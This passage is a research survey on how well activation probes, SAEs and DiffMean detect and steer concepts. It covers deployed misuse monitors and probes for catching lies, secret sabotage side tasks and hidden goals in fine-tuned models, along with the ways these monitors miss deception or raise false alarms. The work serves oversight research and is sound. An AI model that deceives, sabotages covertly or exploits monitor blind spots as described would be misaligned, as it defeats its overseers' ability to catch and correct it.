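Hard negatives barely affect these averages because there are so few. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) used ten of AxBench's concepts, each with 36 positives, 36 ordinary negatives and only 2 to 8 hard negatives. Suppose a detector ranks every positive above all 36 ordinary negatives but can only guess between positives and 5 hard negatives. Its AUROC is (36 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/41 = 0.94, about the same as DiffMean's average. A tool could therefore match the best scores while failing on hard negatives, for example by confusing a financial bank with a river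 bank.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also scored three tools against the hard negatives alone: an SAE, an activation oracle (a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations), and their own method, HARP. HARP has a language model write sentences that match except for the concept, then computes a DiffMean direction from them. HARP and the oracle scored similarly against all negatives, at 0.892 and 0.877, but against hard negatives HARP scored 0.856 and the oracle only 0.756. The SAE scored about 0.70 on both.

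This suggests that a test with more hard negatives would separate tools that now look equal. The evidence is thin, though, because the ten concepts have only 48 hard negatives in total. Part of the gap may also be because the oracle received the average activation of each text, while HARP used the highest-scoring token.

### Labels find better SAE features

By default, the SAE detects a concept with the feature whose automatic label describes that concept. Wu and colleagues also tried computing every feature's AUROC on the 144 training texts and using the feature with the highest score. This raised the average AUROC on the test texts from 0.695 to 0.917.

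The improvement is large because GPT-4o-mini wrote the test texts to fit the label. If the label misdescribes its feature, the feature fails the test, but another feature in the dictionary may fit the description well. The SAEs therefore usually contained a good detector, but the label was often attached to a different feature. But choosing features this way requires labelled examples, and DiffMean does slightly better with the same examples.

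*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) shows that much of the score can come from the selection step. The method clusters activations with similar directions without using labels, then uses the 144 texts to choose one cluster per concept. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, choosing from 5,796 clusters gave an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for an SAE feature chosen the same way and 0.946 for DiffMean.

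A set of only 226 clusters scored 0.889, well above the 0.755 of the default SAE features at that layer. With 500 concepts and 226 clusters, more than half of the concepts must share their detector with another concept. A high score on this test therefore doesn't require a detector specific to its concept.

### The highest token or the average?

Wu and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of how they combine token scores into a score for the whole text. In their account of the task, they use the highest token score, but in their results section they use the mean. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a text of ten tokens mentions a bridge once, so one token scores 10 and the others 0. Another text is vaguely about travel, and every token scores 2. The first text ranks higher by maximum (10 against 2) but lower by mean (1 against 2).

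Many of AxBench's concepts are individual words or symbols, for which the maximum seems more suitable, but the mean might work better for a tone that runs through a whole text. *PoolBench* (2026) tests only this choice. It always uses DiffMean and keeps the texts and layer the same, varying only how the tokens are combined. For seven concepts, such as hedging and negation, it creates negatives by removing or replacing the telltale words in the positive passages, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic.

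### RepBench tests detectors on unfamiliar datasets

AxBench's training and test texts come from the same generating procedure, so a detector may learn quirks of that procedure. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *RepBench*, instead test whether a detector works on a dataset that it wasn't fitted on. They sorted 44,387 texts from 337 public datasets into 94 targets, such as toxicity and mathematical reasoning, with at least two datasets for each. They test each target as follows:

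1. Leave out one of the target's datasets.
2. Compute a direction from the target's other datasets and a set of negatives, which are texts from datasets for other targets.
3. Measure the AUROC on the left-out dataset, using a separate set of negatives.
4. Repeat this for each of the target's datasets and take the median.

When the researchers instead split a target's texts at random, so that the same datasets appeared in training and testing, the AUROC was close to 1 almost everywhere. They attribute this to directions that detect a dataset's characteristic format. This is a strong reason to distrust any detection score from a single dataset.

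With whole datasets left out, the scores were much lower. The table covers 12 models and 94 targets, which makes 1,128 comparisons:

| Tool | Average AUROC | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.814 | 26% |
| Logistic regression (a linear probe) | 0.808 | 46% |
| PCA | 0.764 | 16% |
| J-lens | 0.662 | 12% |

Logistic regression wins far more often than DiffMean but has a slightly lower average, presumably because it does worse on the targets where it fails. Neither is reliably better, so it makes sense to test both on a new dataset when possible.

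PCA does much better here than on AxBench, partly because Li and colleagues compute ten principal components and use the training labels to choose the best one and its sign. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues always use the first component.

The J-lens has to represent each target with a single word. Li and colleagues chose three to eight candidate words per target from its name and description, then used the training datasets to select one. A target such as "abstract rule induction and generalization" has no obvious single word, so the low score may reflect this restriction as much as the quality of the lens.

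The averages use the layer where each tool scored best on the test itself, so they are slightly optimistic. But DiffMean's average on Qwen3-8B ranged only from 0.774 to 0.785 across the layers reported, so the choice of layer probably matters little for that tool.

SAEs took part in only one comparison, at the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B:

| Tool | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.779 |
| Logistic regression | 0.775 |
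| PCA | 0.729 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.678 |

These figures can be compared with each other but apparently not with the main results, where logistic regression scores 0.809 for the same model and layer.

The SAE had an advantage because its feature was selected from about 16,000 using the training labels. On AxBench, this kind of selection brought SAEs within 0.025 of DiffMean, but here the gap is 0.101. The gap is probably larger here because, among so many features, the one that scores best on the training datasets often responds to something peculiar to those datasets.

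### What counts as a positive in RepBench?

RepBench labels a text as positive for a target if it comes from a dataset that tests the target, whether or not the model represents the target while reading it. For "uncertainty metacognition", the sample text is a school arithmetic problem about buying a pen. A question about whether Rosalind Franklin contributed to whole-genome sequencing appears under both "formal deductive reasoning" and "multi step reasoning trace management". DiffMean averages 0.57 on the first target and 0.76 on the second. Some records contain only a pointer to an image or video file.

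Li and colleagues reviewed 64 of their 378 initial matches between datasets and targets, and removed 25. They also checked summarisation, a suspiciously easy target because every text ended with the same instruction to summarise faithfully and concisely. When they gave each dataset its own wording, the AUROC stayed above 0.99, so the detectors didn't depend on that exact sentence. The detectors may still have been recognising a request for a summary rather than whether a summary is faithful.

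The negatives may also make the test easier than it looks. Li and colleagues hold out a whole dataset of positives, but they split a common pool of negatives into training and test halves. Both halves probably contain texts from the same datasets, so a direction can still score higher by responding to the format of the negatives.

### Counting words works nearly as well

AxBench's word-count baseline is a logistic regression that uses only how often each word occurs in a text. It averages 0.914, which is 0.028 below DiffMean. Wu and colleagues included it to show how well a detector can score by using the statistical biases of machine-written text. The test texts have the same confounds as the training texts, so the writer's style and the genre can help separate positives from ordinary negatives.

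GPT-4o-mini wrote both the positives and the hard negatives, so a detector cannot use style to tell them apart. But there are so few hard negatives that relying on style lowers a detector's score only slightly.

Li and colleagues compared activations with word frequencies in a separate matching task. They split each target's datasets into two groups, averaged the activations in each group, and tested whether the two averages from the same target were more alike than averages from different targets. Activations reached an AUROC of 0.755, and TF-IDF, which counts words and word pairs but gives less weight to those found in many texts, reached 0.736. When the task was to pick the right match out of 94, activations gave the right match 12.0% of the time and TF-IDF 10.1%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

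In both benchmarks, word counts achieve more than 90% of the activations' improvement over guessing. These scores are therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything more abstract than vocabulary. They don't prove that the probes themselves rely on vocabulary, because two detectors can reach the same score using different information. Li and colleagues report the word control only for the matching task, so we don't know how well it would do on their left-out datasets.

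Combining several datasets also improves results on the matching task. For 16 targets with enough data, the share of correct matches rose from 20.6% with one dataset in each group to 33.9% with three, and it rose on all 12 models. Averaging over more datasets probably cancels some of each one's peculiarities.

How much activation probes improve on text-based detection varies with the concept. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF detected sycophantic responses with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 for a Gemma model, 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. For a Llama model, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08.

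*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that TF-IDF reached 0.90 on toxicity and 0.98 on jailbreaks. Activation probes did better on toxicity (0.93 and 0.95 on two models) but worse on jailbreaks (0.67 and 0.93). The probes were at a disadvantage because the researchers had transferred them from another model without new labels, while TF-IDF was trained on labelled texts. Sentiment is harder for TF-IDF because it relies on word counts, which can't capture phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

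Word-count classifiers also seem to do worse when the test texts differ from the training texts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a classifier based on word statistics on synthetic conversations, and it did significantly worse than an activation probe on the evaluation datasets. A large lead over word counts on unfamiliar data is much better evidence that a detector works than a high AUROC alone.

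### SAE features against plain probes

A single SAE feature may be too weak a detector to test SAEs fairly. Training a probe on many features at once is a stronger alternative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared such probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the classes, then trained a logistic regression on them.

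They expected SAEs to help most when the data were poor, because a dictionary of meaningful features might stop a probe from learning noise. So they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. In another test, they flipped up to half of the labels.

If many SAE probes are compared with one baseline, at least one is likely to beat it by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose methods as someone might in practice, by picking whichever did best on validation data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the test scores of the two choices. With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. With scarce or unbalanced data, including them gave no meaningful average improvement. For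 noisy labels, the researchers instead compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

SAE probes were also less robust to differences between the training and test texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A reader couldn't have predicted this from an accurate label such as "mentions of living rooms".

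How the tools combine tokens affected the comparison here too. When every probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probes use each feature's highest value across the whole text raised this to 19.6%. But when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, learning how much weight to give each token, SAE probes won on 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that earlier work found an advantage for SAEs because its baselines were too weak.

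More recent results are similar. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained probes to predict an AI agent's decisions about using tools, and those trained on raw activations did better than those trained on SAE features on every reported measure for two models. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared single SAE features with single axes from a standard matrix decomposition, choosing both with 600 labelled texts. The SAE features were no better at detecting the labels, although the number of features to choose from differed from the number of axes.

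Simpler methods can also help when positive examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positives and either an equal number of negatives or several hundred to well over a thousand. For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. Adding one positive written by GPT-4o-mini for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty for each made the probes worse, apparently because they learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

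SAE features may still be useful for finding out what a detector has learned. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They could have found this flaw in the dataset by running an ordinary probe over a large corpus and looking at the tokens it responded to most, but SAE features often come with labels already. *Beyond the Black Box* keeps its SAE probes despite their lower accuracy because, it argues, auditors in fields such as finance need to trace why a monitor raised an alarm.

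Ordinary probes can also fail on unfamiliar data, for example by relying on a topic that always appeared with the concept in training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes are prone to this when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, and that the solution is better sparse coding rather than a return to probes. This may be right, but on the shifted datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues tested, ordinary probes did better than the SAEs available at the time.

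## How well do internal monitors catch deception and misuse?

A probe takes so little compute to run that a developer can apply it to everything a model reads and writes. Google DeepMind runs probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude to flag potential misuse in real time. Researchers have also trained probes to detect lies. Published AUROCs for both uses often exceed 0.95, but a monitor with such a score can still be useless in practice.

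### How a monitor works and what it costs

A monitor of this kind works in four steps:

1. The model processes a conversation as usual, and the monitor copies its activations at one or more layers.
2. A probe turns each token's activation into a score, usually with a dot product.
3. A pooling rule, such as taking the average, combines the token scores into one score.
4. If this score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The developer can then block the answer or pass the conversation to a slower, more accurate check.

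The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds only the dot products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per entry, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A second model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations to read the same token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

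A monitor that uses less computation can perform nearly as well as one that uses more. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. Their best probes did better than a classifier that uses 2% as much computation as the main model, but worse than one that uses 9%. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that probes matched medium-sized language models at recognising conversations that could lead to significant harm, using about a millionth of the computation.

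### Rare harm means many false alarms

Suppose 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful ports of traffic while raising false alarms on 1% of the rest. A million exchanges then include 100 harmful ones. The monitor catches 95 of them, but it also flags 9,999 harmless exchanges, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is right. The false-alarm rate has to fall a hundredfold before about half of the alarms are right:

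| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

These differences barely change AUROC, because false-alarm rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range it covers. Suppose monitor A scores 96% of harmful exchanges above every harmless one and scores the other 4% at random. Its AUROC is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. Monitor B scores every harmful exchange above 98% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 2%, so its AUROC is also 0.98. In the million exchanges above, A can catch 96 harmful ones with no false alarms, while B raises about 20,000 false alarms before it catches any.

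In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure, a linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the runs in which the agent falsified something when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when its threshold flagged 1%.

To avoid this problem, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. It gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

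A second check can make alarms far more reliable. Suppose a language model reads only the 10,094 exchanges that the first monitor flagged, and that it also catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This leaves 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. The calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a probe and a language model may come closer to this than two language models do. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ranked a set of exchanges by each classifier's score, the rankings from the probe and a language model agreed less than the rankings from two language models.

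The second check also adds little to the average cost, which is

cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the share of harmless exchanges that reach the second stage. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the second classifier costs 25%, and 5% of exchanges reach it, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35%.

### Misuse monitors in production

Anthropic built a two-stage system to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the suspicious ones. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

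Training this probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on those sentences, although they contain nothing harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and give the most weight in the loss to the places where the average is highest. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty, even if the exchange later becomes harmful, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange greatly increases the loss.

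Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first generation, which used separate classifiers without probes. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful, at most one in five of these refusals could be correct, but the system would wrongly refuse only about 4 harmless exchanges in 10,000. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

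Google DeepMind's monitor reads the user's prompt and looks for requests that would help with a cyberattack. These are hard to separate from ordinary security work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. They trained most of their probes on short prompts only, then tested them on long ones as well, many of them close to a million tokens:

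| Errors (%) | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

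Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long prompt has more harmless tokens that might score high, so false alarms increase. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. That alone isn't enough, but the probe works on long prompts when it takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

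The windowed probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but alone it would raise too many false alarms. At its false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones would produce about 91 real alarms and 7,000 false ones. (The rate may be lower on general traffic, because the ordinary short prompts in this test were all about coding.) Kramár and colleagues therefore also recommend a cascade. When the probe handled the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to a language model, the weighted error was lower than with either alone, though the error bars were wide.

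In their table of results, one probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%, although they write that this probe outperforms all the language models they tested. The probes did beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had an error of 3.71%. Monitors also tend to do worse against users who try to evade them.

### Trained probes against a prompted judge

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregate and conquer*, the earlier version of a paper on universal steering and monitoring, that probes beat a strong language model. At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor f of the concept and measure how its output changes when each entry of the activation changes. They then average ∇f∇fᵀ over the training examples and take the leading eigenvectors, which are the directions that affect the prediction most. If only the first of three entries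 affects the prediction, the method returns (1, 0, 0). A final predictor combines the readings along these directions from all layers.

This method and simpler ones were compared with GPT-4o on seven benchmarks, five of which are shown here. The figures are F1 scores, and the activations come from Llama models.

| Benchmark | Best detector on activations | Linear regression, all layers | GPT-4o, prompted |
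|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (invented answers) | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.661 |
| FAVA (errors in longer text) | 0.652 | 0.620 | 0.660 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests to agents) | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.127 |
| ToxicChat (toxic messages) | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen (untruthful answers) | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.899 |

The nonlinear step adds little, since plain linear regression comes within 0.04 every time. The comparison with GPT-4o is also uneven. The detectors learned each benchmark's definition of a positive from labelled examples, about 12,000 of them for HaluEval, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. Its score of 0.127 on AgentHarm probably reflects a poor match between the prompt and the labels, because the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.575 when prompted. The results show that a trained probe is a good choice when labels are available, but not that activations reveal something GPT-4o couldn't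 learn from the text.

### Lies on request and lies from training

Deception is a better test of what activations can add, because a lie and an honest mistake can look the same in the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built an influential probe for strategic deception. They ran a model on simple factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. A response's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception outside its training data.

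Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a replication from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the published code mistakenly set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges each response by its average token score. Correcting the threshold lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake didn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

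Cooney and colleagues then compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies learned in training. For the second kind, they fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. They tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe and two other detectors. One is a probe that reads the model's activation at its yes or no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The other measures how the probabilities of "yes" and "no" shift on 50 unrelated questions, without using activations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

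| Median score | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Most lies the model was trained to tell still scored higher than honest answers on the Goldowsky-Dill probe, but the threshold, set on ordinary text, no longer separated them. Training isn't the only cause, because the probe's balanced accuracy was already 0.5, no better than chance, when a model was only prompted to hide the user's gender. The probe therefore fails on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning does seem to explain its drop.

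A language model that read both the reasoning and the answers did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers kept only lies where the lying model's reasoning showed its hidden belief.

### More varied training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with more data and larger probes in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement the model should know, from the earlier text, to be false. In a typical false case, the assistant gives a wrong answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange.

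The researchers tested the probes on agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, an instruction to secretly carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once with "No" and once with "Yes". The suspicion score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers, so it doesn't change if the topic of the conversation raises both equally.

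The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of agent tasks, while the strongest language models that read the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. These small gaps matter when false alarms must be rare. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage had begun than the language model Kimi K3 did. The probes were still improving with more training data when the full training set was used.

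The language models in this comparison couldn't see the agents' reasoning, so the result doesn't show that probes beat monitors that can see it. The researchers also set each threshold on the test data, and the 1% false-alarm rate applies to single steps. If the errors were independent, an honest run of 30 steps would trigger at least one false alarm 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰).

The most convincing evidence that activations add information beyond the text comes from models with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two fine-tuned models that gave the same denial of a goal, though only one of them had it. A monitor that reads only the denial can do no better than guess, but a probe on the activations told the two models apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight such models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the median AUROC was 0.908.

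But a simpler method did equally well on those eight. The researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie, with a median result of 0.913. This method needs access to the model's output probabilities but no trained probe. On the agent tasks, the best probes caught more than this method did.

### Does it matter who wrote the training text?

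Most training text for these probes comes from people or from other models, because models rarely lie without being pushed. A model may represent a lie differently when it reads one than when it produces one. Most of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested contributed none of the training text, and none contributed more than 3%. Their results on agents are therefore good evidence that a probe can transfer from other writers' text to a model's own actions, at least when the training data are varied. It is unclear how much better a probe would do if it were trained on the same number of the model's own lies.

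*AgentDecept* replayed the actions of a Gemini agent through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. Those activations can represent what GLM-4.7-Flash infers from the text, but not what Gemini knew and didn't write down. The probe is therefore a way of reading text that takes little compute, and its score is weak evidence that probes can detect hidden intentions.

### Do the labels record deception?

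Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to evaluating these detectors is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label. The risk motivating this research is strategic deception, in which a model acts because of what someone else will then believe. A poker player who bluffs does this, while an opossum that plays dead misleads by reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector could score perfectly on it and still miss strategic deception.

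Instructions create a similar ambiguity. In most of the tests above, including those of agents with a secret side task, the model was told to deceive, so it may be playing a role without any aim of its own to mislead. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that a false answer is sincere. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model were trying to influence a belief.

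Cooney and colleagues used a test of this kind to check that their models held the beliefs they denied. They asked a model trained to believe that the user is a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb shows the speaker's gender. On such tasks, models built on Qwen 3.6 27B and trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on that belief 78% of the time. Some existing datasets provide weaker evidence that the model is lying. One counts a wrong answer under pressure as a lie, but a language model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of these cases, so some of the supposed lies may have been true.

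Correct training labels don't always settle what a probe measures. Suppose a probe is trained to detect whether "yes" is the true answer to a question, using only conversations where the model is supposed to tell the truth. The true answer is then always the required answer, so the probe could learn to detect either one. If the model must now lie about a question whose true answer is "yes", a probe for truth should give "yes", while a probe for the required answer should give "no". *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that a researcher who mistakes the second kind of probe for the first could wrongly conclude that the model has stopped representing the truth.

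In the same study, deception that models learned because training rewarded it didn't consistently look different inside the model from deception on request. The study first seemed to find a difference, but it didn't reappear in matched pairs of models from other families.

### Persona vectors

A probe can also miss a lie because the model behaves like a different character in different settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials when the system prompt marked the user as a business customer. It flagged only 2% of the same denials when the prompt marked the user as a free customer and the model behaved normally, so an auditor who tested only that setting would probably have missed the deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe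 it has the promotional goal when it serves free customers.

Persona vectors can be used to track changes in a model's character directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Chen and colleagues' method, which starts from a written description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. An automatic procedure produces one group of examples with the trait and one without, and the persona vector is the DiffMean direction between them. Developers can use the vector to steer the model as well as to monitor it.

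If a model's average reading along a flattery vector, on a fixed set of questions, rises from 0.4 before fine-tuning to 1.1 afterwards, the rise suggests that fine-tuning has made the model more inclined to flatter, even if no one intended that. But a DiffMean direction can also pick up length or style, so the rise is a reason to test the model's behaviour but doesn't prove that its character has changed.

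## Does a tool that reads well also steer well?

A tool that reads a concept well can steer badly. On AxBench, the linear probe is among the best detectors but has the second-lowest steering score. DiffMean detects concepts equally well and scores more than twice as high at steering. Researchers still often steer with a probe's direction, or steer at the layer where a probe reads best.

### The best detector also cancels noise

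Suppose the activations in each class scatter around their mean in the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) pattern. A covariance matrix Σ records how much each entry varies and how strongly the entries vary together. If δ is the difference between the two means, the linear detector with the highest AUROC is

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

whereas DiffMean uses δ itself.

For example, suppose the first entry averages 1 higher in polite texts than in impolite ones, and the second averages the same in both, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class, each entry has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with text length. The inverse of Σ is then 1/0.36 times the matrix with rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), so the best detector points along (1, −0.8).

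This detector uses the second entry to cancel noise in the first. The average readings of the two classes are 1 apart along either direction, but the variance of the readings is 1 along δ and 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 along (1, −0.8). The standard deviation therefore falls from 1 to 0.6. For Gaussian classes whose means are d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

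Steering with the same direction also changes an entry that politeness doesn't affect. Adding (1, −0.8) to an impolite text's activation raises the first entry as intended, but lowers the second by 0.8, so the model might write something shorter as well as more polite. A linear detector could still tell these steered activations from those of polite texts with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding δ instead gives the steered and polite activations the same mean. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) quotes a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that when two classes have equal means, the best linear predictor of the class is a constant, which is no better than guessing.

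*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the detector's direction a filter and the DiffMean direction a pattern. Multiplying the filter by Σ recovers the pattern. For example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along δ. The two directions are the same if all entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) accordingly describes DiffMean as a special case of this kind of detector.

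Noise cancelling can't fully explain the AxBench results, because DiffMean detects concepts as well as the probe does on that benchmark. Another likely reason is that the probe learns from only 144 texts in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many different directions can then detect the concept about equally well, and the probe's training doesn't favour those that affect the model's output.

### Directions between the probe and DiffMean

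Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, scaled to length 1, where I is the identity matrix.

A small λ gives a direction close to the best detector, and a large λ gives DiffMean. In the politeness example, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4) and λ = 10 gives (1, −0.07). Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in multiples of the average variance of an activation's entries, because activations are much larger in some models than in others.

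The experiments covered two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared all directions using pushes that changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, so that a direction couldn't do better just by disturbing the model more.

Detection was best when λ was about 1 to 3 times the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for DiffMean. Steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives directions much closer to DiffMean. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the test at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to DiffMean as the best detectors were.

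How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21% to 64% of DiffMean's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as DiffMean, and a direction between the two had an effect 27% to 56% stronger. But most of that advantage seems to come from computing the directions on one kind of text and steering on another. When the texts matched, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. These detectors come from the formula above rather than from training, so a trained probe may behave somewhat differently.

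Detectors also transferred between models more reliably than steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to carry directions across. A transferred detector kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while a transferred DiffMean vector kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect and did worse than the detector in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison favours detectors because AUROC changes little near its maximum. On a scale without that ceiling, detectors still did better in 9 of the 12 cases.

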